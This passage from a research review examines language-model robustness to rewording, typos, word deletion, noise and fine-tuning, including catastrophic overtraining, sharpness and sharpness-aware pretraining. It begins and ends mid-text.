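On GSM8K, the largest model had conflicting results on a third as many questions as the smallest. But models of every size lost between 4 and 6.5 points on average and kept 93% to 94% of their original scores. GSM8K has no answer options, so guessing earns almost nothing and the proportion kept is a fair measure. A small model's results change often, but some of its wrong answers become right after rewording, which partly offsets the losses. A large model's results change less often, but most of the changes are for the worse because it answered nearly every question correctly to begin with. In this family, size therefore predicts how stable individual answers are, but it is almost no help in predicting how much of the average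 score a model keeps.

Stability on SimpleQA is misleading in the same way as on FinQA. The smallest model appears by far the most stable, but it answered none of the original questions correctly.

Average scores can stay the same even when the grades on many individual questions change. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both in the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings. Yet for 23% of the questions, the majority grade differed from the original one. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a far larger effect across eight models and three benchmarks, with accuracy differing by an average of 74.7 points between the best and worst valid phrasings. Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points. The two findings are probably compatible, since averaging reduces the influence of the best and worst phrasings.

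### Typos and altered answer options

Spelling mistakes are a cruder test than paraphrases. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) added typos to 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and tested 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It found no clear correlation between size and robustness. The table gives MMLU results for six of the models with typos in half the words. The last column corrects for random guessing, which scores 25%.

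| Model | Score before | Score after (level) | Drop | Proportion retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.9 | 70.1 | 6.8 points | 87% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.7 | 58.1 | 10.6 points | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 57.7 | 5.8 points | 85% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 3.4 points | 91% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 53.1 | 47.0 | 6.1 points | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 46.0 | 40.5 | 5.5 points | 74% |

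Across all 12 models, those with higher starting scores tended to lose more in absolute terms (a correlation of about 0.4) but to keep a larger proportion of their above-chance score (about 0.55). More capable models therefore look more robust only by the second measure. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models, so the results are compatible with capability having a moderate protective effect or none.

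The exceptions suggest that training matters too. Phi-3.5-mini had the second-highest starting score and the largest drop. Kodavali and Singh suspect that its training on synthetic and carefully filtered text exposed it to little messy writing. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by training a similar model on messier data.

They also describe Gemma-2-2B as resilient on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, but this seems to be a mistake. The model scored 7.35% on the clean questions, worse than guessing, and about 22% on questions full of typos. Typos are unlikely to triple a model's score, so something probably went wrong with the clean run.

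Kodavali and Singh conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes models more robust. They used IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When they changed the instructions, for example to a ban on semicolons, scores fell by 2.85% on average, and tuned models held up better than base models. But the correct response changed along with the instruction, so this tests whether a model can follow a slightly different instruction, which is what instruction tuning is for. The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to typos. With errors in half the words of the MMLU questions, the base version of Gemma 7B kept 91% of its above-chance score and the tuned version kept 74%, while the two versions of Mistral 7B kept 81% and 83%.

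Altering the answer options lowered scores much more than typos did. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of these", making that the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.4% to 5.4% on MMLU. The tuned Gemma-2-2B fell less, from 56.9% to 28.5%, despite starting lower. Llama's final score was far below chance, so it must have been choosing one of the wrong options almost every time.

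Researchers were already separating robustness from performance in 2024. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared seven models on questions with changes such as typos, odd capitals and paraphrases. They objected to the usual measure, the proportion of the score lost, because it treats gains and losses differently. If a question's score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the loss is 87.5%. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is 700%. And if the original answer was wrong, the proportion is undefined whenever a reworded version succeeds, so researchers leave those questions out. They proposed an alternative based on Cohen's h, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions:

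h = (2/π) × (arcsin √after − arcsin √before)

In this scaled form, it ranges from −1 to 1, and the two changes above become −0.5 and +0.5. Its average absolute value over questions measures instability.

By this measure, the two best performers, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, were less robust than Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters. Most of the difference comes from PopQA, a set of factual questions on which Flan-T5-XXL was right only 13% of the time and Llama 3 70B 37% of the time. On the other two datasets, where both models scored about 80% or more, they have the same average instability, 0.07. Flan-T5-XXL probably looks more robust because, again, it is consistently wrong, so the result may not contradict the idea that more capable models are more robust.

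### Removing words that carry the meaning

An ideal model would score just as well when the input is paraphrased or contains a typo. Other experiments delete so much of the input that a careful reader couldn't work out the answer. A model should then lose most of its above-chance score. If it doesn't, either the test can be passed without understanding the text or the model has already learned the answers.

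In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested models on natural language inference after removing all the nouns. In this task, a model must decide whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They measured what proportion of each model's above-chance score remained, with chance set at one third. The models were eight large language models, along with RoBERTa and other smaller models fine-tuned for language tasks.

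The two main benchmarks, MNLI and the newer ANLI, gave very different results. Annotators wrote MNLI's hypotheses by following simple instructions, while those working on ANLI had to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

| System | MNLI, retained without nouns | ANLI, retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
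| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

All systems that answer directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size had little influence on retention. The two Olmo 3 models share the same training data, and the larger scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI items, but their retention differed by only two points on MNLI and five on ANLI.

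These figures depend on a correction for answer bias. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of MNLI items the same label. Its raw accuracy gives a retention of 22%, but that figure reflects both lost information and a drift towards one label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score across all items before picking the highest, which raised retention to 49%. The scores needed for this correction are not available from Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so the table may understate their retention.

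In an invented example, the premise is "The committee approved the budget on Friday" and the hypothesis is "The committee never approved the budget". Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "The never approved the", which a model could still label a contradiction because annotators often use negation when asked to write one. With only nouns and verbs, the hypothesis becomes "committee approved budget", which the premise appears to imply.

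Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call such cues shortcuts and tested for them with a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It got 54% right on MNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI, compared with 33% for guessing. In the three language models that were most robust on MNLI, removing nouns lowered accuracy by 2 to 7.5 points less on the items this classifier could solve than on the rest. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "never", lowered accuracy more on the items the classifier could solve.

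Memorisation is another possible explanation, since MNLI is old and widely copied and models may have seen it in training. The researchers searched for exact 13-word sequences in the public pretraining data of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, the reverse of what we would expect if memorisation were the explanation. Items whose premises were found also lost about as much as the others. However, this kind of search misses paraphrased copies and doesn't cover models whose training data are secret.

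A stronger test used items that could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers collected sentences from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some in the style of MNLI and some without MNLI's usual cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because most items had a single annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, but memorization does not easily explain a reversal in every model tested.

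Shortcuts can't explain all of these results, since several of the commercially hosted models showed no sign of relying on hypothesis cues in MNLI itself. The researchers accept that these models may have memorised some of MNLI. Prior knowledge can have a similar effect. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no biomedical questions that come with evidence passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed, probably because they already knew the medicine. This is a flaw in a test of reading comprehension.

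Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the only system whose retention on ANLI was nearly as high as on MNLI. It also had the highest score on intact ANLI items, 77.9%. Across all nine systems in the table, retention on ANLI rises with the original ANLI score, with a correlation of about 0.8. More capable models may be able to infer more from the words that remain. But without Grok the correlation falls to 0.67, which is not statistically significant with eight systems, and Grok's figures come from only 400 items per task.

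## Longer pretraining and fragile models

Unlike rewording a question, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and fine-tuning experiments have produced the clearest cases of a better model being less robust. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can keep improving as a base model while becoming less robust to further training. After enough pretraining, a later checkpoint can score higher than an earlier one before fine-tuning but lower afterwards, which they call catastrophic overtraining.

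The finding matters because developers now train small models for a very long time. According to a widely used rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 2 7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the amount given by this rule. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, more than 90 times the amount for its size. Developers have had little reason to stop early, because small models are cheaper to run and the extra tokens keep raising their scores.

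### The OLMo-1B checkpoints

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of them, trained on 0.04 trillion to about 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each one in the same ways. The checkpoints come from a single run, so differences between developers can't explain the results. The proxies for capability are the number of pretraining tokens and the base model's benchmark scores, which rise together.

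The main perturbation was instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests with preferred replies. For each checkpoint, the researchers tried seven learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They kept the rate with the best result on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares the replies with a reference model's. They then tested the fine-tuned models on ordinary benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage).

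The base models improved steadily on every benchmark with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval (by up to 3%), ARC (by about 2%), PIQA and HellaSwag. It did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining had not improved results after fine-tuning.

On the ordinary benchmarks, the later checkpoint started higher and finished lower, so it was less robust whether judged by final score, drop in score or proportion of the score retained. The shape of the scoring scale can't produce such a reversal, so the reversal is better evidence than a difference in drops alone. The result is also worse than the pattern in people with high cognitive reserve, who may decline faster after a dementia diagnosis but can stay ahead of people with less reserve for years.

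The result depends on what the fine-tuning teaches and what the researchers test. Springer and colleagues also used LLaVA, a method that connects a language model to a vision model and trains it to answer questions about pictures. Later pretraining checkpoints did better on the picture tasks but lost more of their earlier language ability. On PIQA, the loss was large enough that extra pretraining lowered the final score.

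"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" did not find catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may mean that larger models are more robust, or only that this one had not trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to deteriorate after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. At 3 trillion tokens, the 7B model had seen only about 430 per parameter, and it would need more than 17 trillion tokens to match the smaller model's ratio. However, nobody has shown that this ratio determines when deterioration begins.

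### Noise and fine-tuning in small models

An important drawback of using checkpoints from a single run is that later checkpoints have both seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate, because developers usually lower the rate gradually during pretraining (learning-rate decay). Springer and colleagues removed this difference by pretraining their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on six budgets from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end of every run.

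They measured the damage by perplexity on held-out web text of the kind used in pretraining. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.00 gives a perplexity of about 20, and lower is better.

The simplest perturbation was random noise. The researchers added an independent random number to every weight:

damaged weights = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ denotes the trained weights and γ the strength of the noise. Σ describes the spread of each layer's weights before training, so the noise is scaled to each layer but doesn't depend on how long the model trained. Models with the same γ therefore receive equally strong noise, as a fair test of buffering requires.

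At any fixed strength of noise, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. At first, further pretraining improves the base model by more than it adds to the damage, so perplexity after the noise falls. Later the added damage exceeds the improvement and perplexity after the noise rises, which makes a plot of it against pretraining tokens U-shaped. The turning point comes earlier with stronger noise, and with weak noise it may not appear until a model has trained on a very large number of tokens.

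The researchers then replaced the noise with real fine-tuning on mathematics, computer code, question answering and text classification. It's harder to change every model's weights by the same amount this way, so they used the same learning rate for all of them. This was a reasonable substitute because the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and depended little on the amount of pretraining. The pattern was the same as with noise. Fine-tuning at a given rate did more harm to longer-trained models, and at high enough rates, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. At some of these rates, extra pretraining also worsened performance on the fine-tuning task.

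In practice, engineers choose the learning rate that works best for the new task. If longer-trained models do well with a lower rate, their weights will move less, which could cancel out their greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- If the best rate stays the same as pretraining gets longer, both general ability and the new task eventually suffer.
- If the best rate falls slowly, the new task may keep improving while general ability suffers.
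- If the best rate falls quickly, neither suffers.

Their results with tuned learning rates were mixed. In the 30-million-parameter models, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets they highlight, and performance on the new task for two. They report neither problem for SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. A learning rate below the best one can delay the damage to general ability, but the model then learns the new task less well.

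### Why a better model can end up worse

A standard approximation shows how greater sensitivity can overturn a lead. Let L be the pretraining loss, θ the weights of the base model and δ the change that fine-tuning or noise makes to them. For a small change,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g is the gradient, or the slope of the loss in each direction. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and the middle term disappears. With random noise, it also disappears on average, because the noise is as likely to push the weights downhill as uphill. This leaves the loss before the change plus

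forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

where the curvature is δᵀHδ divided by the squared distance. Moving the weights twice as far therefore does four times the damage, and moving them the same distance in a model with three times the curvature does three times the damage.

Researchers measure sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move, by the curvature of the loss. They often report the curvature in the steepest direction, but for random noise the sum of the curvatures over all directions matters more. Springer and colleagues show that if the loss is exactly quadratic, adding noise with standard deviation λ to every weight raises the loss on average by ½λ² times that sum.

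In this invented example, the later checkpoint has a lower loss but three times the curvature.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| Curvature in the direction of the change | 2 | 6 |
| Loss after a squared distance of 0.04 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Loss after a squared distance of 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Loss after a squared distance of 0.10 | 3.10 | 3.20 |

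The late checkpoint forgets three times as much at every distance. After light fine-tuning it still has the lower loss, so it is better judged by level and worse judged by the drop. After heavier fine-tuning it is worse by both. The two checkpoints are level when the squared distance equals twice the gap in loss divided by the gap in curvature:

2 × 0.10 / (6 − 2) = 0.05

The best checkpoint to start from therefore depends on how much fine-tuning will change the weights. Two teams comparing the same pair of checkpoints could reach opposite conclusions only because one used a higher learning rate.

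The approximation fails when the change is large. Springer and colleagues compared it with the real loss in three small models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. It was accurate for very small amounts of noise, but with more noise the real loss was substantially higher than predicted. The same thing happened as they moved the weights in a straight line from a base model to a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. They conclude that sharpness alone does not explain how badly fine-tuning hurts a model. Sharpness describes the loss very close to the starting point, and fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond that region.

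Dropping the slope is also questionable for fine-tuning. Developers rarely train large language models until the loss stops falling, so some slope usually remains, and fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction rather than a random one. The curvature also depends on that direction. A checkpoint can be fragile when fine-tuned on one dataset and robust when fine-tuned on another, so a single sharpness figure can't measure its robustness to fine-tuning in general.

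Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for why sensitivity increases during training, based on a simplified two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise can then disrupt that feature, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to σ. Suppose that amount is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1.00 and noise raises it by 0.50, which is a net improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and noise raises it by 0.15, so the noisy network would have done better without that feature.

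They prove a similar result for fine-tuning in the same kind of network. If the new task differs enough from pretraining and nothing limits how far the weights move, longer pretraining eventually raises the pretraining loss measured after fine-tuning. Penalizing this movement can delay the increase, but the network then fits the new task less well. Real language models are not linear, so the proof shows that catastrophic overtraining can arise from ordinary learning, but not whether it arises this way in practice.

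### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility to learning-rate decay. They argue that decay lets a model become sharper during pretraining, and that sharper models forget more when fine-tuned.

Their argument starts from a limit on how sharp a model can become at a given learning rate. Imagine a single weight *w* in a valley with its lowest point at zero and curvature *h*. Each step of gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weight downhill in proportion to the slope:

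new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away as before. If the curvature is 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and each step takes the weight further away. Training is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, which here is 20.

Rofin and colleagues build on 2021 work by Cohen and colleagues, which found that a neural network's sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers around that value. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, so sharpness can rise much higher near the end of pretraining.

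Cohen and colleagues' result applies to training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Language model training uses small batches, usually includes each text only once, and uses optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that language models behave the same way, so they looked for signs of this behavior in released checkpoints.

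Calculating the steepest curvature of a model with billions of weights is too expensive, so they estimated sharpness from the effect of a tiny amount of noise:

estimated sharpness = average of D_KL(predictions with noise, predictions without noise)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after on a sample of pretraining-style text. Pythia-14M is small enough that the steepest curvature can be calculated exactly, and the estimate followed it closely throughout pretraining.

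This estimate measures sensitivity to noise, so it can't explain why later checkpoints are sensitive to noise. But fine-tuning is a different perturbation, so the estimate would be informative if it predicted forgetting after fine-tuning.

Rofin and colleagues measured checkpoints from five models and found that sharpness increased during pretraining. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B were the most useful because their developers kept the learning rate constant for a long stretch and then lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. Since the models were training on new tokens the whole time, this suggests that more tokens alone are not enough to make a model sharper.

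They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured the drop in average accuracy on six benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, the drop suddenly increased when the developers started lowering the pretraining learning rate. From then on, fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more. The researchers measured this change as the angle between the main directions of variation in the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The angle was about the same for all checkpoints from the constant-rate phase and rose sharply for those from the decay phase.

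These measurements track how much performance a model loses during fine-tuning rather than how well it performs afterward. In the invented example above, the late checkpoint forgets three times as much after light fine-tuning but still finishes ahead. Catastrophic overtraining requires a growing loss, but a growing loss is not enough to establish it. The SmolLM3 result is therefore better evidence about what causes forgetting than about which checkpoint a developer should use.

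Rofin and colleagues also tried to test directly whether learning-rate decay raises sharpness. They resumed pretraining SmolLM3 from a checkpoint in the constant-rate phase for 2,000 more steps, once at the same constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000. They expected sharpness to rise only in the run with decay, but the two runs looked similar, and sharpness seemed to fall slightly in both. The researchers suspect that 2,000 steps were too few or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed the result. Either explanation may be right, but they tested neither, and they accept that they cannot claim causation.

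Differences in the final learning rate can't explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models. The rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The two findings may be compatible, because a longer run also spends more steps at low rates. Under their schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of training, so a run on 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps in that range as one on 4 billion. Sharpness could keep growing during those steps. To separate the effects of token count and decay length, researchers would need to vary them independently.

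Some other research supports a role for sharpness. Rofin and colleagues cite Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025), who found that quantization error increased as the learning rate decayed, and Watts and colleagues (2026), who found that controlling sharpness during pretraining reduced forgetting. Sharpness seems to be part of the explanation for forgetting, but no direct test has yet confirmed that learning-rate decay causes the sharpness in large language models.

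### The fine-tuning procedure

A high learning rate in fine-tuning also increases forgetting, even when the model learns the new task equally well. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at a range of learning rates, then compared the resulting models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at higher rates had lower benchmark scores, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the base model.

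To find out why, the researchers examined individual training steps. As they lengthened a step, the model's representations changed roughly in proportion, but the fine-tuning loss improved by less and less. For example, if doubling the length of each step doubled the change in representations but made only 1.6 times as much progress on the new task, the representations would change 25% more by the time the model reached the same loss.

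At a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints were more likely to overshoot the lowest loss available in a step, and their representations changed more, as if the rate were higher. This fits the formula for a single weight, where the outcome depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature, so increasing either has the same effect.

Rofin and colleagues recommend using the lowest fine-tuning rate that does not compromise performance on the new task. However, their comparison used the loss on the fine-tuning data, so it does not show how best to trade forgetting against performance on new examples.

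The transition to fine-tuning can matter as much as the rate. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH and on Tulu, another set of instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning, they too found that performance declined with longer pretraining. They then tried a method called loss smoothing, which starts with the pretraining objective and gradually replaces it with the new one:

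training loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

The value of α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps, then stays at 1. Early training therefore discourages changes that would damage what the model has already learned.

With loss smoothing, performance held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the best result on Tulu came from the final checkpoint. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining examples throughout fine-tuning also reduced the decline. The same checkpoint can therefore look fragile or robust depending on the fine-tuning method. But both methods need the pretraining data or something similar, and a company that downloads a model often has neither.

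### How general is the effect?

Patil and colleagues, a separate group, partly replicated Springer and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, but on checkpoints from the same pretraining run. Both groups averaged over several fine-tuning runs. These repeats show how much results vary between fine-tuning runs, but not whether a second OLMo-1B, pretrained from scratch with the same settings, would begin to deteriorate at the same point or at all.

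The differences in the OLMo-1B results are also small, at 2% or 3%. Springer and colleagues tried seven learning rates, with neighboring rates up to a factor of five apart, so a checkpoint whose best rate fell between two of them might look slightly worse than it is. The broader pattern is more convincing than the exact turning point because it also appears in their own small models and under random noise, which involves no learning rate.

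*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how easily small disturbances during fine-tuning lead to different final models. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models, but could make it less stable in OLMo and the older MultiBERT language models. This is only indirect evidence that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive, because two fine-tuning runs could diverge a great deal without either one forgetting much.

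Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) come closest to a contrary result in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They studied 106 checkpoints with up to 901 million parameters to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens when a model can make several attempts at each question. Small models trained on many tokens still beat larger models trained on fewer after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained small model found a correct answer 56.1% of the time after standard fine-tuning, compared with 29.0% for the best model trained with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

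These figures don't contradict Springer and colleagues, because Roberts and colleagues measured success on the task that the fine-tuning taught, not what the models had forgotten. Small models also got more attempts. The SciQ winner, with 149 million parameters, could make about six attempts with the compute its 901-million-parameter rival needed for one. Fine-tuning reduced the amount of overtraining that Roberts and colleagues recommend, which they see as consistent with overtrained models being harder to fine-tune. The extra pretraining can still be worthwhile for a developer who needs a cheap model for one narrow task, even if the model forgets more of everything else.

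No group appears to have published a failed replication of catastrophic overtraining, though a negative result on such a specific question would be easy to miss. The lack of tests on larger models is a more serious gap, as no published test of the effect seems to go beyond 8 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which they acknowledge are small by modern standards, and measured sharpness in models of up to 8 billion.

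## Models with equal scores but unequal retention

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run, such as those of OLMo-1B, differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes the later ones fragile. A cleaner test is to apply the same perturbation to two models with equal scores on the capability proxy and compare how much performance each retains. If one reliably retains more, the difference must come from something the proxy doesn't measure.

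Matching people on their first test score misled some researchers on ageing, because a single result depends partly on luck. Luck matters much less when researchers match models on validation loss, because the loss is an average over many tokens and they can measure it repeatedly on the same model.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) was an early comparison of models with the same pretraining loss. Larger models did better than smaller ones on downstream tasks, and later checkpoints did better than earlier ones even after the loss had stopped falling. But the paper measured how well the models did on new tasks, not how much of their earlier ability they kept.

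### The learning–forgetting frontier

A retention test can be unfair even when two models start with the same score, because during fine-tuning a model both learns the new task and forgets some of what it knew, and the learning rate affects both. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore fine-tuned each base model many times with different settings. For each run, they measured the loss on held-out examples of the new task and the loss on held-out pretraining text. The learning–forgetting frontier is the set of runs that no other run from the same base model beats on both losses.

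Suppose two base models both have a pretraining loss of 3.40, and researchers fine-tune each at three learning rates. The table gives each run's loss on the new task, then its loss on pretraining text.

| Fine-tuning learning rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.60 / 3.45 | 1.50 / 3.50 |
| Medium | 1.50 / 3.48 | 1.40 / 3.60 |
| High | 1.40 / 3.55 | 1.30 / 3.75 |

A is more robust than B, but comparing them only at the medium rate exaggerates the difference. At that rate, pretraining loss rises two and a half times as much in B (0.20) as in A (0.08), but B also learns more. When both models reach 1.50 on the new task, pretraining loss has risen by 0.08 in A and 0.10 in B. When both reach 1.40, the increases are 0.15 and 0.20. With other numbers the frontiers could cross, and the better starting model would then depend on how much it has to learn.

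A frontier depends on the range of settings tried, including the choice of optimizer, the rule that uses the slope of the loss to change the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared two optimizers. In its GPT-2 experiments, the best frontier always came from fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining. A study that fine-tuned every model with one optimizer could therefore make models pretrained with the other look more fragile than they are.

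### Sharpness-aware minimization

To get base models that differed in sharpness, Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the model's current weights. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a small distance ρ of those weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient *g* at the current weights θ.
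2. Move the weights a distance ρ straight uphill, to θ + ρ*g*/‖*g*‖, where the loss is roughly the worst nearby.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to θ and take the downhill step with the second gradient.

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the whole step is

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ + ρ*g*/‖*g*‖)

Watts and colleagues instead passed the second gradient to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. SAM needs two gradients per step, so it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

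An example with two valleys shows why this leads to flatter regions. The narrow valley has a lowest loss of 2.90 and a curvature of 6, and the wide one has a lowest loss of 2.95 and a curvature of 2. Moving 0.2 from the bottom raises the loss by half the curvature times 0.2², which is 0.12 in the narrow valley and 0.04 in the wide one. The highest loss within that distance is therefore 3.02 in the narrow valley and 2.99 in the wide one. Ordinary training favours the narrow valley, while SAM favours the wide one even though it gives a slightly worse base model.

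### Small models matched on pretraining loss

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens of web text, some with AdamW alone and some with SAM. They fine-tuned them on five datasets of computer code (StarCoder), two kinds of mathematics, instructions (Tülu 3) and music (MusicPile). They did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which if anything favoured AdamW.

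The largest difference they highlight is between 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on StarCoder. At the same loss on code, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, so the SAM model showed 80% less forgetting. The benefit of SAM was smallest with fine-tuning on Tülu 3, perhaps because that dataset's text is closest to the pretraining data.

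These two models had seen the same number of tokens, but their pretraining losses may have differed, since SAM's base models had similar or slightly worse losses than AdamW's. SAM might therefore train more slowly, so that training ends before its models reach the fragile stage that Springer and colleagues found. This would also explain why SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

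Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. For each fine-tuning dataset, they chose a loss on the new task that every checkpoint could reach, and recorded the lowest pretraining loss each checkpoint could keep while reaching it. The SAM models consistently forgot less. With AdamW, lowering the base model's loss below about 3.43 often made the fine-tuned model worse on three of the datasets. The SAM models kept improving over the same range. The 20- and 150-million-parameter models showed similar trends.

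This comparison is the best evidence that pretraining loss isn't sufficient to predict retention. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data and starting loss, so they rank the same whether retention is measured by the final loss or by how much the loss rose. Slower training can't explain the SAM models' better retention, because a SAM model usually needs at least as many tokens as an AdamW model to reach a given loss, and extra tokens tend to make models more fragile.

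The SAM models also degraded less under perturbations that involve no training. In 60-million-parameter models trained on the most tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss two to three times as much after AdamW as after SAM, and random noise produced the same pattern.

Lower sharpness seems to be at least part of the reason. The loss of the SAM models curved less in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, and Watts and colleagues attribute the benefit to this rather than to the weights moving less. However, the second-order approximation usually overestimated forgetting in their experiments, especially after long pretraining or at high fine-tuning rates. Springer and colleagues found underestimates instead. Curvature may help to rank models like these, but it doesn't reliably predict how much they will forget.

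### The best settings for the base model and for retention

Developers can also influence sharpness without SAM by adjusting the pretraining learning rate. Watts and colleagues varied the peak rate and the length of the final phase, during which the rate falls. The table shows the best settings for 60-million-parameter models trained with AdamW on 192 billion tokens.

| Setting | Lowest loss in the base model | Best frontier after fine-tuning on code |
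|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
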